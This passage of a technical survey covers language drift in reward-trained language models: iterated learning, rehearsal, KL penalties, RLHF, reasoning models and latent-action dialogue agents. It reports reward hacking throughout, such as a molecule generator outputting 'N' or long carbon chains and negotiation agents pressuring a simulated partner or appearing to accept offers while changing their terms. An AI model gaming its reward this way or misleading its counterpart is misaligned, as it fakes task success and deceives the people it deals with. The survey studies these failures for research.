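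None of these runs used REINFORCE. In the translation game, the German network's loss is differentiable, so the only obstacle to ordinary gradient training is the English message, which consists of discrete words. Lu and colleagues got around this with a method called the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator. At each position, the French-to-English network computes

y = softmax((log p + g) / τ)

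where p holds its probabilities for the next word, g is random noise and τ sets how sharply y concentrates on one word. The network sends the word with the highest value in y. When the German loss sends a gradient back, training treats the chosen word as if it were the whole vector y, which can change smoothly. The gradient then tells the network how each word probability should change to improve the German.

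This method, unlike REINFORCE, gives a separate signal for each word, but without an anchor the English still collapsed into strings of full stops and invented words such as "cfighting". Drift therefore does not depend on policy gradients or their crude way of assigning credit.

### What happens when the anchor is removed

Lu and colleagues tested whether seeded iterated learning had made the networks resistant to drift by stopping it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continuing with reward training alone. Each time, the English score began to fall sharply while the German score kept improving.

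The risk of drift evidently persists beyond the first few updates, so a careful start is not enough to prevent it. Networks that had kept their English through 60,000 steps lost it once the protection ended. The zigzag in Lowe and colleagues' photograph game shows the same thing on a smaller scale, because each block of self-play undid some of the preceding supervised training.

The teacher drifts in every round, and the imitation phase has to remove the damage before it accumulates. In most rounds, the student did produce English that was more predictable under the language model than the English of the teacher it had just imitated.

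### Combining the two methods

In October 2020, Lu and colleagues reported that in longer runs with rehearsal, the English score held up for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly collapsed. This happened repeatedly. Raising α delayed the collapse, but high values lowered the German score.

They suspected that the two losses conflicted because the supervised training used talks while the game used captions. To check, they measured the angle between the two gradients. Early in training the gradients were roughly perpendicular, so a step that helped one loss had little effect on the other. When the English collapsed, the gradients began to point in opposite directions. This is consistent with their suspicion, but the collapse could also have caused the conflict. A network whose English has collapsed needs large corrections from the human text, and these would naturally oppose the reward.

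Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its networks gave much lower probabilities to human translations than networks trained with rehearsal did. This is probably because the student never sees human text after the start.

The combined method, supervised seeded iterated learning, adds rehearsal to the teacher's training:

- Teacher: L_task + α L_human
- Student: imitation of the teacher's messages

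The teacher stays closer to human English, and the student never trains on two conflicting losses at once. In the translation game, this method matched the German scores of seeded iterated learning and rehearsal, avoided the collapse and finished with the highest English score. It gave human translations a higher probability than seeded iterated learning did, but a lower one than rehearsal did. Mixing human text into the student's training data instead was unstable and needed careful tuning to come close to these results.

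Training for 200,000 steps took 24 hours with either the combined method or rehearsal alone, 18 hours with seeded iterated learning, and 17 hours with unprotected training. The extra computation is modest, but the combined method again needs human text, which seeded iterated learning was meant to make unnecessary.

### A failed replication

Two years later, another team that included two of the method's inventors could not make seeded iterated learning work. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2022), in *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, rebuilt the translation game and obtained these results with recurrent networks:

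| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 32.6 | 18.0 |
| French-to-English network frozen | 32.6 | 25.1 |
| Reward only | 30.0 | 30.3 |
| Rehearsal | 32.9 | 28.5 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 27.7 | 24.3 |

Seeded iterated learning damaged the English more than unprotected training did, and the German translations were worse than when the French-to-English network was not trained at all. The method also failed with transformers. The researchers worked on the problem for many months with the team that wrote the original paper. They traced the failure to the paper's central claim, which they could not reproduce, that a student can end up better than the teacher it imitates.

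The 2020 results may still be correct, because the new version started from stronger networks, used REINFORCE and had little drift to begin with, so the method had less to correct. But the method was supposed to work across tasks, and here it failed on a close copy of the game in which it had succeeded. Later work still uses the idea of repeatedly pulling a model back during reward training. The same group's Elastic Reset periodically returns the model to an average of its earlier parameters, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discusses it among current work on such resets.

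Rehearsal was more dependable and kept the English intact in both versions of the game, although in 2022 it scored 1.8 points lower on German than reward training alone. The 2022 runs lasted only 40,000 steps, so they could not have shown a collapse at 150,000. But a developer who stops training once the gains no longer justify the drift, as Noukhovitch and colleagues recommend, might never train for that long.

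### Whether the listener drifts too

Noukhovitch and colleagues also criticized the usual measure of drift, English BLEU. It scores how well the French-to-English network writes, which matters if people will read its messages. But a flight-booking system takes requests from people, so it matters more whether the system still understands ordinary English.

They called the loss of this ability receiver drift. To measure it, they gave the English-to-German network captions written by people and scored its German. They found almost no receiver drift with any of the methods. The network that had trained alongside an unprotected partner even translated human captions better than one whose partner had been frozen.

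The translation game is an easy test in this respect, because the German network always trains on correct human German. It can learn that "punk" means "child" and still understand the word "child". Its partner's English had also drifted very little in these experiments.

Before this problem had a name, researchers had found listeners that got worse at understanding people. In Lowe and colleagues' zigzag, the scores fell because agents handled human captions less well after self-play. In the strategy game that Jacob and colleagues studied, the executor's reading of "swordman" shifted while joint reward training raised the pair's win rate against scripted opponents from 30.3% to 65.7%. Unlike the German network, that executor learned only from a reward for winning, with no human reference.

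## Penalizing distance from the pretrained model

Rehearsal requires suitable human text throughout reward training, while a KL penalty requires only a frozen copy of the pretrained model. When the model in training writes a text, the copy computes how likely it would have been to write it. The reward drops if the model in training is much more likely than the copy to write that text.

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) took this idea from control theory and applied it to neural networks that generate melodies and molecules. As in summarization, the reward could specify only part of what makes an output good. Sequence Tutor keeps the pretrained model in the objective throughout training, whereas MIXER and similar methods use it only as a starting point.

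### The objective and its optimum

Let p(y) be the probability that the pretrained model gives to an output y, and q(y) the probability that the trained model gives to it. The KL divergence between them is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y))

It is zero when the two models agree on every output, and it grows as q moves probability onto outputs that p considers unlikely. Training maximizes

L(q) = E[r(y)] / c − KL(q ‖ p)

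where E[r(y)] is the trained model's average reward. The constant c sets how much the reward counts against the penalty, and a larger c keeps the model closer to where it started. Later papers usually multiply the whole expression by c, call the constant β, and write the objective as the reward minus β times the divergence.

The best possible q has a simple formula. Both terms are averages over q, so they can go into one sum:

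L(q) = Σ q(y) × [r(y)/c + log p(y) − log q(y)]

Now define a distribution q* that reweights the pretrained model by the exponential of the reward:

q*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/c) / Z

Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/c) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The first two terms in the brackets equal log q*(y) + log Z, so the objective becomes

L(q) = log Z − KL(q ‖ q*)

Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at q = q*. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues gave this proof in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022). In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

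An example with three outputs shows how much protection the penalty gives. Suppose the pretrained model writes an ordinary sentence with probability 0.90, a rarer sentence with probability 0.099 and a piece of gibberish with probability 0.001. The faulty reward is 0.4 for the ordinary sentence, 0.5 for the rarer one and 1.0 for the gibberish.

| Model | Ordinary sentence | Rarer sentence | Gibberish |
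|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Optimum, c = 0.2 | 83% | 15% | 2% |
| Optimum, c = 0.1 | 57% | 17% | 26% |
| Optimum, c = 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 99% |
| Optimum, no penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The penalty discourages drift but does not forbid it. If one output is k times less likely than another under the pretrained model, it needs c × ln k more reward to become equally likely. The gibberish is 900 times less likely than the ordinary sentence, and ln 900 is about 6.8. At c = 0.2, the gibberish needs 1.36 more reward but earns only 0.6 more, so it remains less likely. At c = 0.05, it needs only 0.34 more, so it becomes the more likely output. The two are equally likely when c is about 0.088.

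The penalty adds up over the words of a text. Ten words that are each 100 times less likely than a normal choice add c × 46, or 4.6 at c = 0.1, while one such word adds 0.46. A KL penalty should therefore be better at preventing thoroughly broken text than at preventing a small habit, such as one meaningless token at the end of every sentence.

### How the penalty differs from a fluency reward and from rehearsal

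The penalty is equivalent to two rewards:

−KL(q ‖ p) = E[log p(y)] + H(q)

The first term is the average log-probability of the model's outputs under the pretrained model, which rewards fluency. The second is the entropy of q, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more outputs.

Without the entropy term, the best strategy is to put all the probability on the single output with the highest value of r(y)/c + log p(y). In the three-output example, that output is the ordinary sentence when c is above 0.088 and the gibberish when c is below it. The rarer sentence never appears, although it has a higher reward than the ordinary one. A fluency reward alone similarly favors the few most probable sentences. In the translation game, the agents that received one used fewer distinct words than the supervised model.

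Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would not solve this, because training on reward alone would still favor a model that produces only the highest-scoring text. They concede that a user of a translator or summarizer may want only the best output, but a chatbot that always gave the same answer would be a poor one.

Rehearsal computes its loss on human-written text, while the KL penalty is computed on the model's own outputs. The penalty therefore applies to the new task's inputs, whereas the translation networks had rehearsed on talks instead of captions. But it does little to stop a model from losing outputs it used to produce. A model that always produced the ordinary sentence would diverge from the pretrained model by only 0.105, even though its rehearsal loss on the rarer sentence would be infinite. The penalty also preserves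 the pretrained model's mistakes, which human text could correct.

### Melodies and molecules

For the melody experiment, Jaques and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies wandered, and 63.3% of their notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. The researchers then based a reward on rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key, starting on the tonic (the key's home note) and repeating short motifs.

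They compared three algorithms. The first, Q-learning with the pretrained model's log-probability added to the reward, leaves out the entropy term of the KL penalty. The other two, Ψ-learning and G-learning, include the whole penalty. G-learning learns only a correction, which it combines with the pretrained model's probabilities.

| Measure | Pretrained | Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
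| Notes in excessively repeated runs | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |

The size of each reward largely determined which rules the models learned. Excessive repetition lost a melody 100 points. At the setting used, c = 0.5, that penalty multiplies the melody's weight at the optimum by exp(−200), which practically rules it out. Having a single highest note earned a melody only 3 points, and the models got worse on that measure.

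To check how much the models had kept from the songs, the researchers measured the probability that the pretrained network gave to each note. With reward alone, the average log-probability fell to −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026, the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible events. All three penalized models stayed above this level over 3 million training steps.

In 192 pairwise comparisons of melodies, listeners significantly preferred each of the penalized models to the pretrained one. They rated Q-learning and Ψ-learning about equally, so Q-learning's lack of an entropy term apparently did little harm here. The researchers had worked around it by sampling notes according to its learned values instead of always playing the highest-valued one. The listeners did not hear the model trained on reward alone, so the test shows that the reward improved the music but not that the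 penalty was necessary.

The molecule experiment shows a weakness of the method. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters, and only about a third of the strings from the pretrained network described valid molecules. The reward favored validity, ease of synthesis and two measures of suitability as a drug. Despite the penalty, the model could exploit this reward by repeatedly producing the one-character molecule "N", which stands for ammonia, or by writing long chains of carbon atoms, "CCCCC…". This is probably because carbon is very common in the training data, so each extra "C" adds little to the penalty, and a one-character molecule is penalized for only one character.

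Jaques and colleagues manually closed these loopholes by penalizing strings that were shorter, or had longer runs of carbon, than any in the training data. The share of valid molecules then rose from 30.3% to 35.8%. The score for solubility in fat compared with water rose from 2.07 to 4.21, and the molecules became easier to synthesize. But overall drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, because the model still tended to generate simple molecules with a lot of carbon.

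### The cost of English in a communication game

*Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) used a KL penalty with agents that started without a language. A sender saw a photograph and wrote a message, and a receiver used the message to find the photograph among 127 others. The penalty measured the distance between the sender's messages and a language model trained on human captions.

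The penalty lowered the receiver's accuracy at finding the right photograph from 95.65% to 52.51%, the same as for a receiver trained on captions written by people. The agents' own code evidently suited this game much better than caption-like messages did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to English, because the people who wrote the captions were not trying to distinguish one picture from 127 others.

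The penalty did make the messages more like language in one respect. Havrylov and Titov removed the most important word from each message and measured how far the probability of the right picture fell. It fell by 0.193 for the unrestricted code, 0.258 with the penalty and 0.287 for human captions. The unrestricted code spread information more evenly over its symbols, whereas English concentrates it in words such as nouns.

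But the penalty did not make those words keep their usual meanings. The language model was not given the photographs, so a fluent caption received the same penalty whether or not it fit the picture. The researchers warned that "red" could come to mean blue. In the later picture game with cartoon scenes, the reference model was a captioner that was given the target scene, so the penalty also depended on whether the caption fit the scene. But it only partly restored people's understanding.

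### Chatbots rewarded for users' reactions

Conversation has no reference answer or final score, so in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) drew rewards from how people reacted to a chatbot. They put more than 40 dialogue models online and recorded 14,232 exchanges. The reward went up when users typed more, kept chatting, expressed positive feelings or laughed (detected by counting occurrences of "ha"). It also went up when the bot's reply was close in meaning to the user's message or asked a question.

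The bots learned only from these recordings and could not try new replies during training, which makes drift more likely. The algorithm, a form of Q-learning, estimates the future reward of each possible next word and favors the word with the highest estimate. For words that rarely appear in the recordings, the estimates are mostly noise, and the highest are likely to be too high. If the bots could try those words, the rewards they received would reveal the error. Because they can't, a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model has to keep them from using those words.

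The researchers then had 90 crowdworkers chat with the new bots and rate them on seven-point scales.

| Training | Quality | Fluency | Relevance | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no penalty | 1.87 | 2.36 | 1.91 | 2.58 |
| Q-learning among words the pretrained model suggests | 1.64 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 2.09 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 2.38 | 2.56 |
| Ψ-learning with KL penalty | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.31 | 3.47 |

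The bots with a KL penalty did significantly better overall. The unpenalized bot had learned to ask a question in every turn and to use all 30 allowed tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". The penalized bots wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite, a change in style that required little divergence from the pretrained model.

Sampling candidate words from the pretrained model and picking the one with the highest estimated reward did not work. The network that estimated the rewards had drifted away from ordinary language, so its estimates for ordinary words were poor.

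The ratings were still low, and Jaques and colleagues note that the bots drew better reactions than the pretrained model but no better quality ratings. The penalty had prevented most of the damage, but this reward did not improve the conversations. One penalized bot, without being asked anything in particular, replied "i'm sorry, but i'm glad to see what you think." Among the bots trained on a single reward, those trained on users' positive and negative feelings got the best quality rating, 2.47, while those trained on users' explicit votes got 2.14, probably because people seldom voted.

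### The penalty in RLHF

Two months after the dialogue paper, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI adopted the penalty for a reward learned from people's judgments. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) cites both earlier papers as the source of the penalty. The researchers asked people to choose the best of four texts, trained a second network to predict these choices, and used its predictions as the reward for GPT-2.

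They gave three reasons for the penalty. It encourages variety, as an entropy bonus does. It keeps the model near the kinds of text that people had judged, because the learned reward is unreliable elsewhere. It also encourages qualities that the reward doesn't measure. When people judged only whether a story continuation was happy, the penalty was needed to keep the story coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, a model rewarded by an automatic measure of positive feeling wrote "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!".

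Runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the pretrained model, so for some tasks Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to reach a chosen distance. They also compared their models with the theoretical optimum q*, which they estimated by sampling. After 2 million training texts, the models still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same distance, so the formula for q* describes a goal that training usually doesn't reach.

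The penalty can keep a model's writing fluent without making its content acceptable. In one case, a programming error reversed the reward, but the penalty still pushed the model to stay close to natural language. The model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt, because the instructions told raters to give such text very low ratings.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLHF still typically includes a KL penalty to limit how far a model can exploit errors in the learned reward.

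### Weaker penalties in reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer, often weaken or drop the penalty. The reward for these models usually comes from checking the final answer, so there is no learned reward to exploit.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from a pretrained model with no supervised examples of reasoning. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and the output followed a simple format. The KL coefficient was 0.001. If the penalty applies to the probability of the whole text, one point of reward offsets the penalty for 1,000 tokens that are each about 2.7 times less likely under the reference model than under the current one. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, about 25 times in all, so the penalty could slow drift but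 not limit the total distance from the pretrained model.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and several universities, removed the penalty. The paper argues that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, so the restriction is unnecessary. DAPO scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's method on the same base model. But DAPO also changed several other parts of the training, and its step-by-step comparison of the changes does not isolate the effect of removing the penalty. *BFS-PO* (2026) still uses DAPO's recipe.

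The DAPO team found gibberish and repeated words in very long answers. They attributed this to GRPO averaging the loss within each answer, which gives each token of a long answer less weight and so barely penalizes bad passages. They changed the averaging and penalized excessive length.

Other experiments have varied the penalty more directly, though mostly they measured skill rather than language:

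- *APO* (2025) trained models that reason about images. Without a penalty they did better on a reasoning benchmark at most points in training, but they forgot more and did worse on general benchmarks.
- In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), on theorem proving, a stronger penalty stopped a decline in the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. It brought little improvement over the original model.
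- *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that with a weak penalty, GRPO produced very short answers, some with no reasoning at all.
- *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to find its way to a given viewpoint. Success fell from 24.8% to 15.0% with a coefficient of 0.05 and to 9.4% with 0.01.

These results suggest that when answers are easy to check, a weaker penalty can improve performance on the task being trained, but somewhat harm other abilities. The last result also shows that a penalty cannot fix reward training that is failing for other reasons.

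### Mixed languages and what it costs to prevent them

R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The reward did not depend on the wording of the reasoning, just as the negotiation agents' reward had not depended on grammar.

Some of this mixing may help the model. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traced it mainly to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers and found more of it on harder questions. Forcing a model to reason in one language significantly lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. This suggests that the model reasons better in a mixture than in either language alone. But it had already learned to mix before it was restricted, so a model trained in one language from the start might lose less accuracy.

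A model can also drift into ordinary text in the wrong language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that as GRPO training went on, models asked to reason in less common languages reverted to the language that dominated their pretraining. A KL penalty probably does little to prevent this, because the pretrained model already assigns quite high probability to text in that language. The problem also occurs in models trained by imitation. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The model kept to the right language in English and Chinese but often failed to in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu.

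For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of readable examples and then added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward slightly reduced performance, which the company accepted for readability. Whether such a reward reduces performance may depend on the model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment with a small model in which rewarding only accuracy reduced language consistency to zero, and adding a consistency reward restored it with no loss of accuracy.

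DeepSeek adds its language reward to the others, so training can still favor less consistent language if that makes a correct answer more likely. *R3S* (2026) instead gives no reward unless the reasoning and the answer are in the right language, follow the required format and contain no degenerate repetition. A correct answer that meets these conditions earns 1 point, and a wrong one earns 0.1. Breaking the rules therefore never increases the reward, but the rules cover only what a program can detect. Reasoning that follows them but makes no sense to a reader would still earn full reward if the final answer were correct.

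## Rewarding the choice of what to say

A KL penalty discourages unusual wording, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. Another approach uses reward to train only the agent's choice of what to say, such as proposing a price of $150. A separate model trained on human text then writes the sentence, so the reward can't change the wording directly. The rerankers in the picture game used the same principle, but they chose among finished sentences.

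Let c be the conversation so far, z the decision and x the message. The probability of a message is a sum over the possible decisions:

p(x | c) = Σ p(z | c) × p(x | z, c)

Word-level REINFORCE adjusts the probability of every word in x. Here, REINFORCE adjusts only p(z | c), and p(x | z, c) doesn't change after supervised training. Suppose the agent can express the decision to demand the hats as either "I would like the hats" or "hats me". If it demands the hats and gets a good deal, it becomes more likely to demand them again, but the relative odds of the two wordings stay the same.

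### Dialogue acts written by hand

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, applied this idea to haggling. They collected 6,682 dialogues in which crowdworkers bargained over items from Craigslist, a classified-ads site. Their agent replies in three steps:

1. A parser uses keyword rules to turn the partner's message into a dialogue act, a short label for the kind of move and any price or items it mentions. "How about 150?" becomes propose(price=150).
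2. A manager, which is a small neural network, reads the acts so far and picks the next one, such as counter(price=245).
3. A generator finds messages that people sent in similar situations to perform that kind of act, picks one and fills in the new price.

The manager first learned to choose dialogue acts by imitating human dialogues, then trained with REINFORCE against a fixed partner. It chose from fewer than ten kinds of act, and people had written all the sentences, so the reward could lead the system to use an unsuitable sentence but could not make the generator's grammar worse.

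He and colleagues compared this agent with word-level agents on Craigslist bargaining and Deal or No Deal. The three rewards they used were the agent's own gain, the fairness of the deal and the length of the dialogue. Crowdworkers chatted with the agents and rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had shown reasonable human behavior. Human partners scored 4.3 on Craigslist and 4.6 on Deal or No Deal.

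| Training | Craigslist, words | Craigslist, acts | Deal or No Deal, words | Deal or No Deal, acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Reward for own gain | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Reward for fairness | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Reward for length | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The word-level agents mostly learned to repeat themselves. On the Craigslist task, three sentences made up 81.6% of the messages from the agent trained for its own gain, and the other two agents used only three sentences each. The word-level agent rewarded for longer conversations told a seller "it's in good condition condition" about the seller's own item, then repeated it. The act-level agent with the same reward kept conversations going by asking questions.

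The comparison probably exaggerates the act-level agents' advantage, because the word-level agents, unlike the original Deal or No Deal agents, received no supervised updates during reward training. The ratings cover behavior as well as language, which helps explain why most of the act-level agents' ratings also fell after reward training.

### Decisions learned from data

Defining acts and labeling dialogues with them takes a lot of work, as *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. An agent can instead learn its own set of decisions as latent variables, which are codes that nobody labels in the training data. The network learns to use these codes because they help it predict what people say.

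Wen, Miao and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Intention Dialogue Models*, built an early system of this kind that helped users find restaurants in Cambridge, England. Reward training changed only the small network that chose among 100 learned intentions. On recorded dialogues, the system met the user's request 84.6% of the time, up from 63.2%, while BLEU hardly changed. People who talked to it rated its naturalness at 4.29 before reward training and 4.28 after. However, the reward included BLEU, which would have discouraged drift anyway.

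In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) returned to Deal or No Deal with codes that represented a message's effect on the negotiation. They trained each code to predict the partner's next message and the likely deal, but not the words of the message. Messages with the same effect could therefore share a code even if their wording differed. For example, "i want the hat" shared a code with a longer message that also offered the partner everything else. A generator then learned to turn codes into sentences. It could not see what the items were worth to the agent, so it had to rely on the code.

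The codes also improved planning with rollouts. Many candidate messages had previously been paraphrases of the same offer, so Yarats and Lewis had the model choose several different codes first and generate one sentence for each. Against an agent that did not plan, the average score was 5.08 without rollouts, 7.81 with ordinary rollouts and 8.41 with the more varied candidates.

When the reward changed only the network that predicts codes, the agent repeated a message in 1% of dialogues. An agent whose parameters were all open to the reward did so in 12%, despite additional supervised training. In games with people, though, the advantage in language was small:

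| Agent | Score with people | Language rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level, supervised | 5.30 | 3.56 |
| Word-level, reward-trained | 6.01 | 3.52 |
| With codes, supervised | 5.42 | 3.68 |
| With codes, reward-trained | 6.26 | 3.60 |

Reward training lowered both language ratings slightly, and the word-level agent lost no more than the agent with codes. A carefully tuned word-level agent could evidently improve its score without becoming unreadable.

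### A larger code and a frozen decoder

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, used a much larger code, with ten variables that each had 20 possible values, or about 10 trillion combinations. An encoder read the conversation and sampled a code, and a decoder wrote the reply from it. Both first learned from human dialogues, and reinforcement learning then changed only the encoder.

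During supervised training, a small penalty kept the encoder from becoming too certain about which code to use. Without the penalty, the agent's best reward on Deal or No Deal was 4.23 instead of 7.27. The researchers attribute this to a lack of exploration, since an agent that nearly always picks the same codes rarely discovers better ones.

The table compares this agent with a word-level agent that received one supervised update for every four reward updates. Both played against the same simulated partner, a supervised model. The perplexity figures are for human messages, and the last column counts the different messages each agent sent across all test scenarios.

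| Agent | Perplexity | Reward | Deals closed | Distinct messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, supervised | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Latent-action, supervised | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Word-level, reward-trained | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Latent-action, reward-trained | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The word-level agent earned slightly more reward but moved much further from human text. The latent-action agent's perplexity also rose. Its decoder had not changed, so the increase must come from its decisions: it now assigns lower probabilities to the codes that lead to what people said. The word-level agent's larger increase could reflect changes in both its decisions and its English.

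### Exploiting the partner in good English

The word-level agent managed with only five messages because it had found a flaw in the simulated partner, which eventually agreed if the agent kept insisting on the hat and the ball. In one game that Zhao and colleagues published, the agent sent "I need the hat and ball" three times. The partner gave in, although the hat was worth 6 of its 10 points.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the latent-action agent learned real strategies instead, such as asking what the partner wanted. But their printed examples suggest that it exploited the same weakness more politely. In both games, the agent asks for certain items, the partner objects or asks for something else, the agent rewords its demand, and the partner accepts. Counting distinct messages cannot reveal this, because each rewording counts as a new message. Nobody tested these agents with people.

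He and colleagues tested their act-level agent with people. Trained for its own gain, the agent learned to make an offer and refuse to change it, because the simulated partner usually agreed after a few rounds. This frustrated people. On Craigslist, the agent got its target price on average when it made a deal, but it closed only 22% of negotiations, compared with 84% before reward training. On Deal or No Deal, its average score with people fell from 5.2 to 3.3.

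Readable acts at least make this kind of behavior easy to correct. He and colleagues built another version that learned the sequence of acts from people but used hand-written rules to set its offers, such as splitting the difference between two prices. It was rated 3.6 on Craigslist and 4.2 on Deal or No Deal, higher than any of the reward-trained agents.

Agents can also exploit a partner through planning. Like the original negotiators, Yarats and Lewis's agents sometimes seemed to accept an offer while changing its terms, but they did this only when they used rollouts.

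A faulty measure of success has a similar effect. Wen and colleagues scored their restaurant system on recorded conversations, so the user's next messages stayed the same whatever the system said. The safest policy was therefore to give out as much information as possible early on. After reward training, the system supplied addresses and phone numbers before anyone asked for them.

### The costs of fixed wording

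Hand-designed dialogue acts limit what an agent can learn to say. In the Craigslist dialogues, people offered free delivery, asked for a couple of movies to be included with a DVD player, or mentioned a sick mother. The acts recorded little beyond the kind of move and the price, so the manager could not learn when such tactics would work. The generator might retrieve one, but only because the earlier conversation had used similar words.

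Learned codes can express more, but the decoder may not handle every code. Zhao and colleagues also trained agents on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations between tourists and an information clerk. The reward was the success rate, which depended on whether the agent provided all the information the tourist requested.

| Agent | Success before | Success after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
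| Word-level | 61.0% | 79.1% | 18.9 | 1.4 |
| Latent-action | 57.4% | 79.2% | 19.1 | 12.8 |

The word-level agent, which received no supervised updates in this run, wrote strings of train numbers and dates with little grammar between them. Mixing in supervised updates improved its language but limited its success. The latent-action agent did far better, but its BLEU still fell by a third with a frozen decoder. Some of that drop probably comes from including more information than the human reply did, and some may come from codes unlike those the decoder saw in training. Zhao and colleagues suspected this mismatch when they tried continuous codes, which often made reward training unstable.

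The generator's mistakes also remain. In 1,000 dialogues, Yarats and Lewis found 23 messages in which their agent contradicted itself, such as by saying it needed the hat and then offering it. A simpler model without codes did so 11 times. Reward training that changes only the choice of code can teach the agent to avoid codes that often lead to such messages, but it cannot teach the generator to stop making these mistakes.

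### Whether a large vocabulary causes drift

A word-level agent chooses from its whole vocabulary at each step. This set of choices, called the action space, has about 2,700 words in Deal or No Deal and tens of thousands in most language models. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the size of the action space is a core cause of instability in reward training.

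The latent-action results cannot confirm this, because the method makes three changes at once. It shrinks the action space, makes one decision per message instead of one per word, and freezes the decoder. Any of these could have protected the language.

An experiment that kept words as actions suggests that freezing parts of the model matters more than the choice of actions. In *Structured Fusion Networks for Dialog*, Mehri, Srinivasan and Eskenazi (2019) trained a MultiWOZ agent with a policy gradient at every word. They froze the parts that had learned to interpret requests, choose acts and write sentences, and updated only the network that combined their outputs. After reward training, the agent's BLEU was 16.3, compared with 12.8 for the latent-action agent and 1.4 for the ordinary word-level agent. Its success rate was lower, at 72.1%, so weaker optimization may account for some of the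 difference, but its language did not collapse even though it chose each word from the whole vocabulary.

Ramamurthy and colleagues tested a smaller action space more directly. They trained GPT-2 to write positive continuations of film reviews, and one version could choose each word only from the most likely candidates, which together held 90% of the probability. With a KL penalty, perplexity was 33.8 with or without this restriction. Without the penalty, perplexity rose to 41.9 for the unrestricted version and 41.4 for the restricted one, so limiting the choice of words did almost nothing to prevent drift. This may be partly because the allowed words came from a recent copy of the model in training, so the list could drift along with the model.

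Reward training can have a larger effect when the vocabulary is smaller. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) cut the output vocabulary of translation models to 1,000 tokens, from between 17,000 and 31,000. Reward training then raised BLEU by an average of 1.2 points across four languages, compared with 0.3 with the large vocabulary. The small-vocabulary models had more room to improve because they started from lower scores, but training also moved more probability toward the correct tokens. With a faulty reward, this faster learning would probably speed up the drift, but the experiment cannot confirm this because Yehudai and colleagues did not measure fluency.

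Choshen and colleagues also point out that a pretrained model mostly samples likely words, so it tries fewer words than its vocabulary contains. Agents with far fewer choices can still drift in meaning, as the misreading of "swordman" in the strategy game showed.

Using acts or codes seems to protect against drift mainly because the reward does not update the parameters that generate the sentences. A large action space makes learning slower and noisier, which is a good reason to use acts or codes, but these results do not show that it also causes drift. A direct test would train a latent-action agent twice, once with the decoder frozen and once with the decoder trained on the reward.

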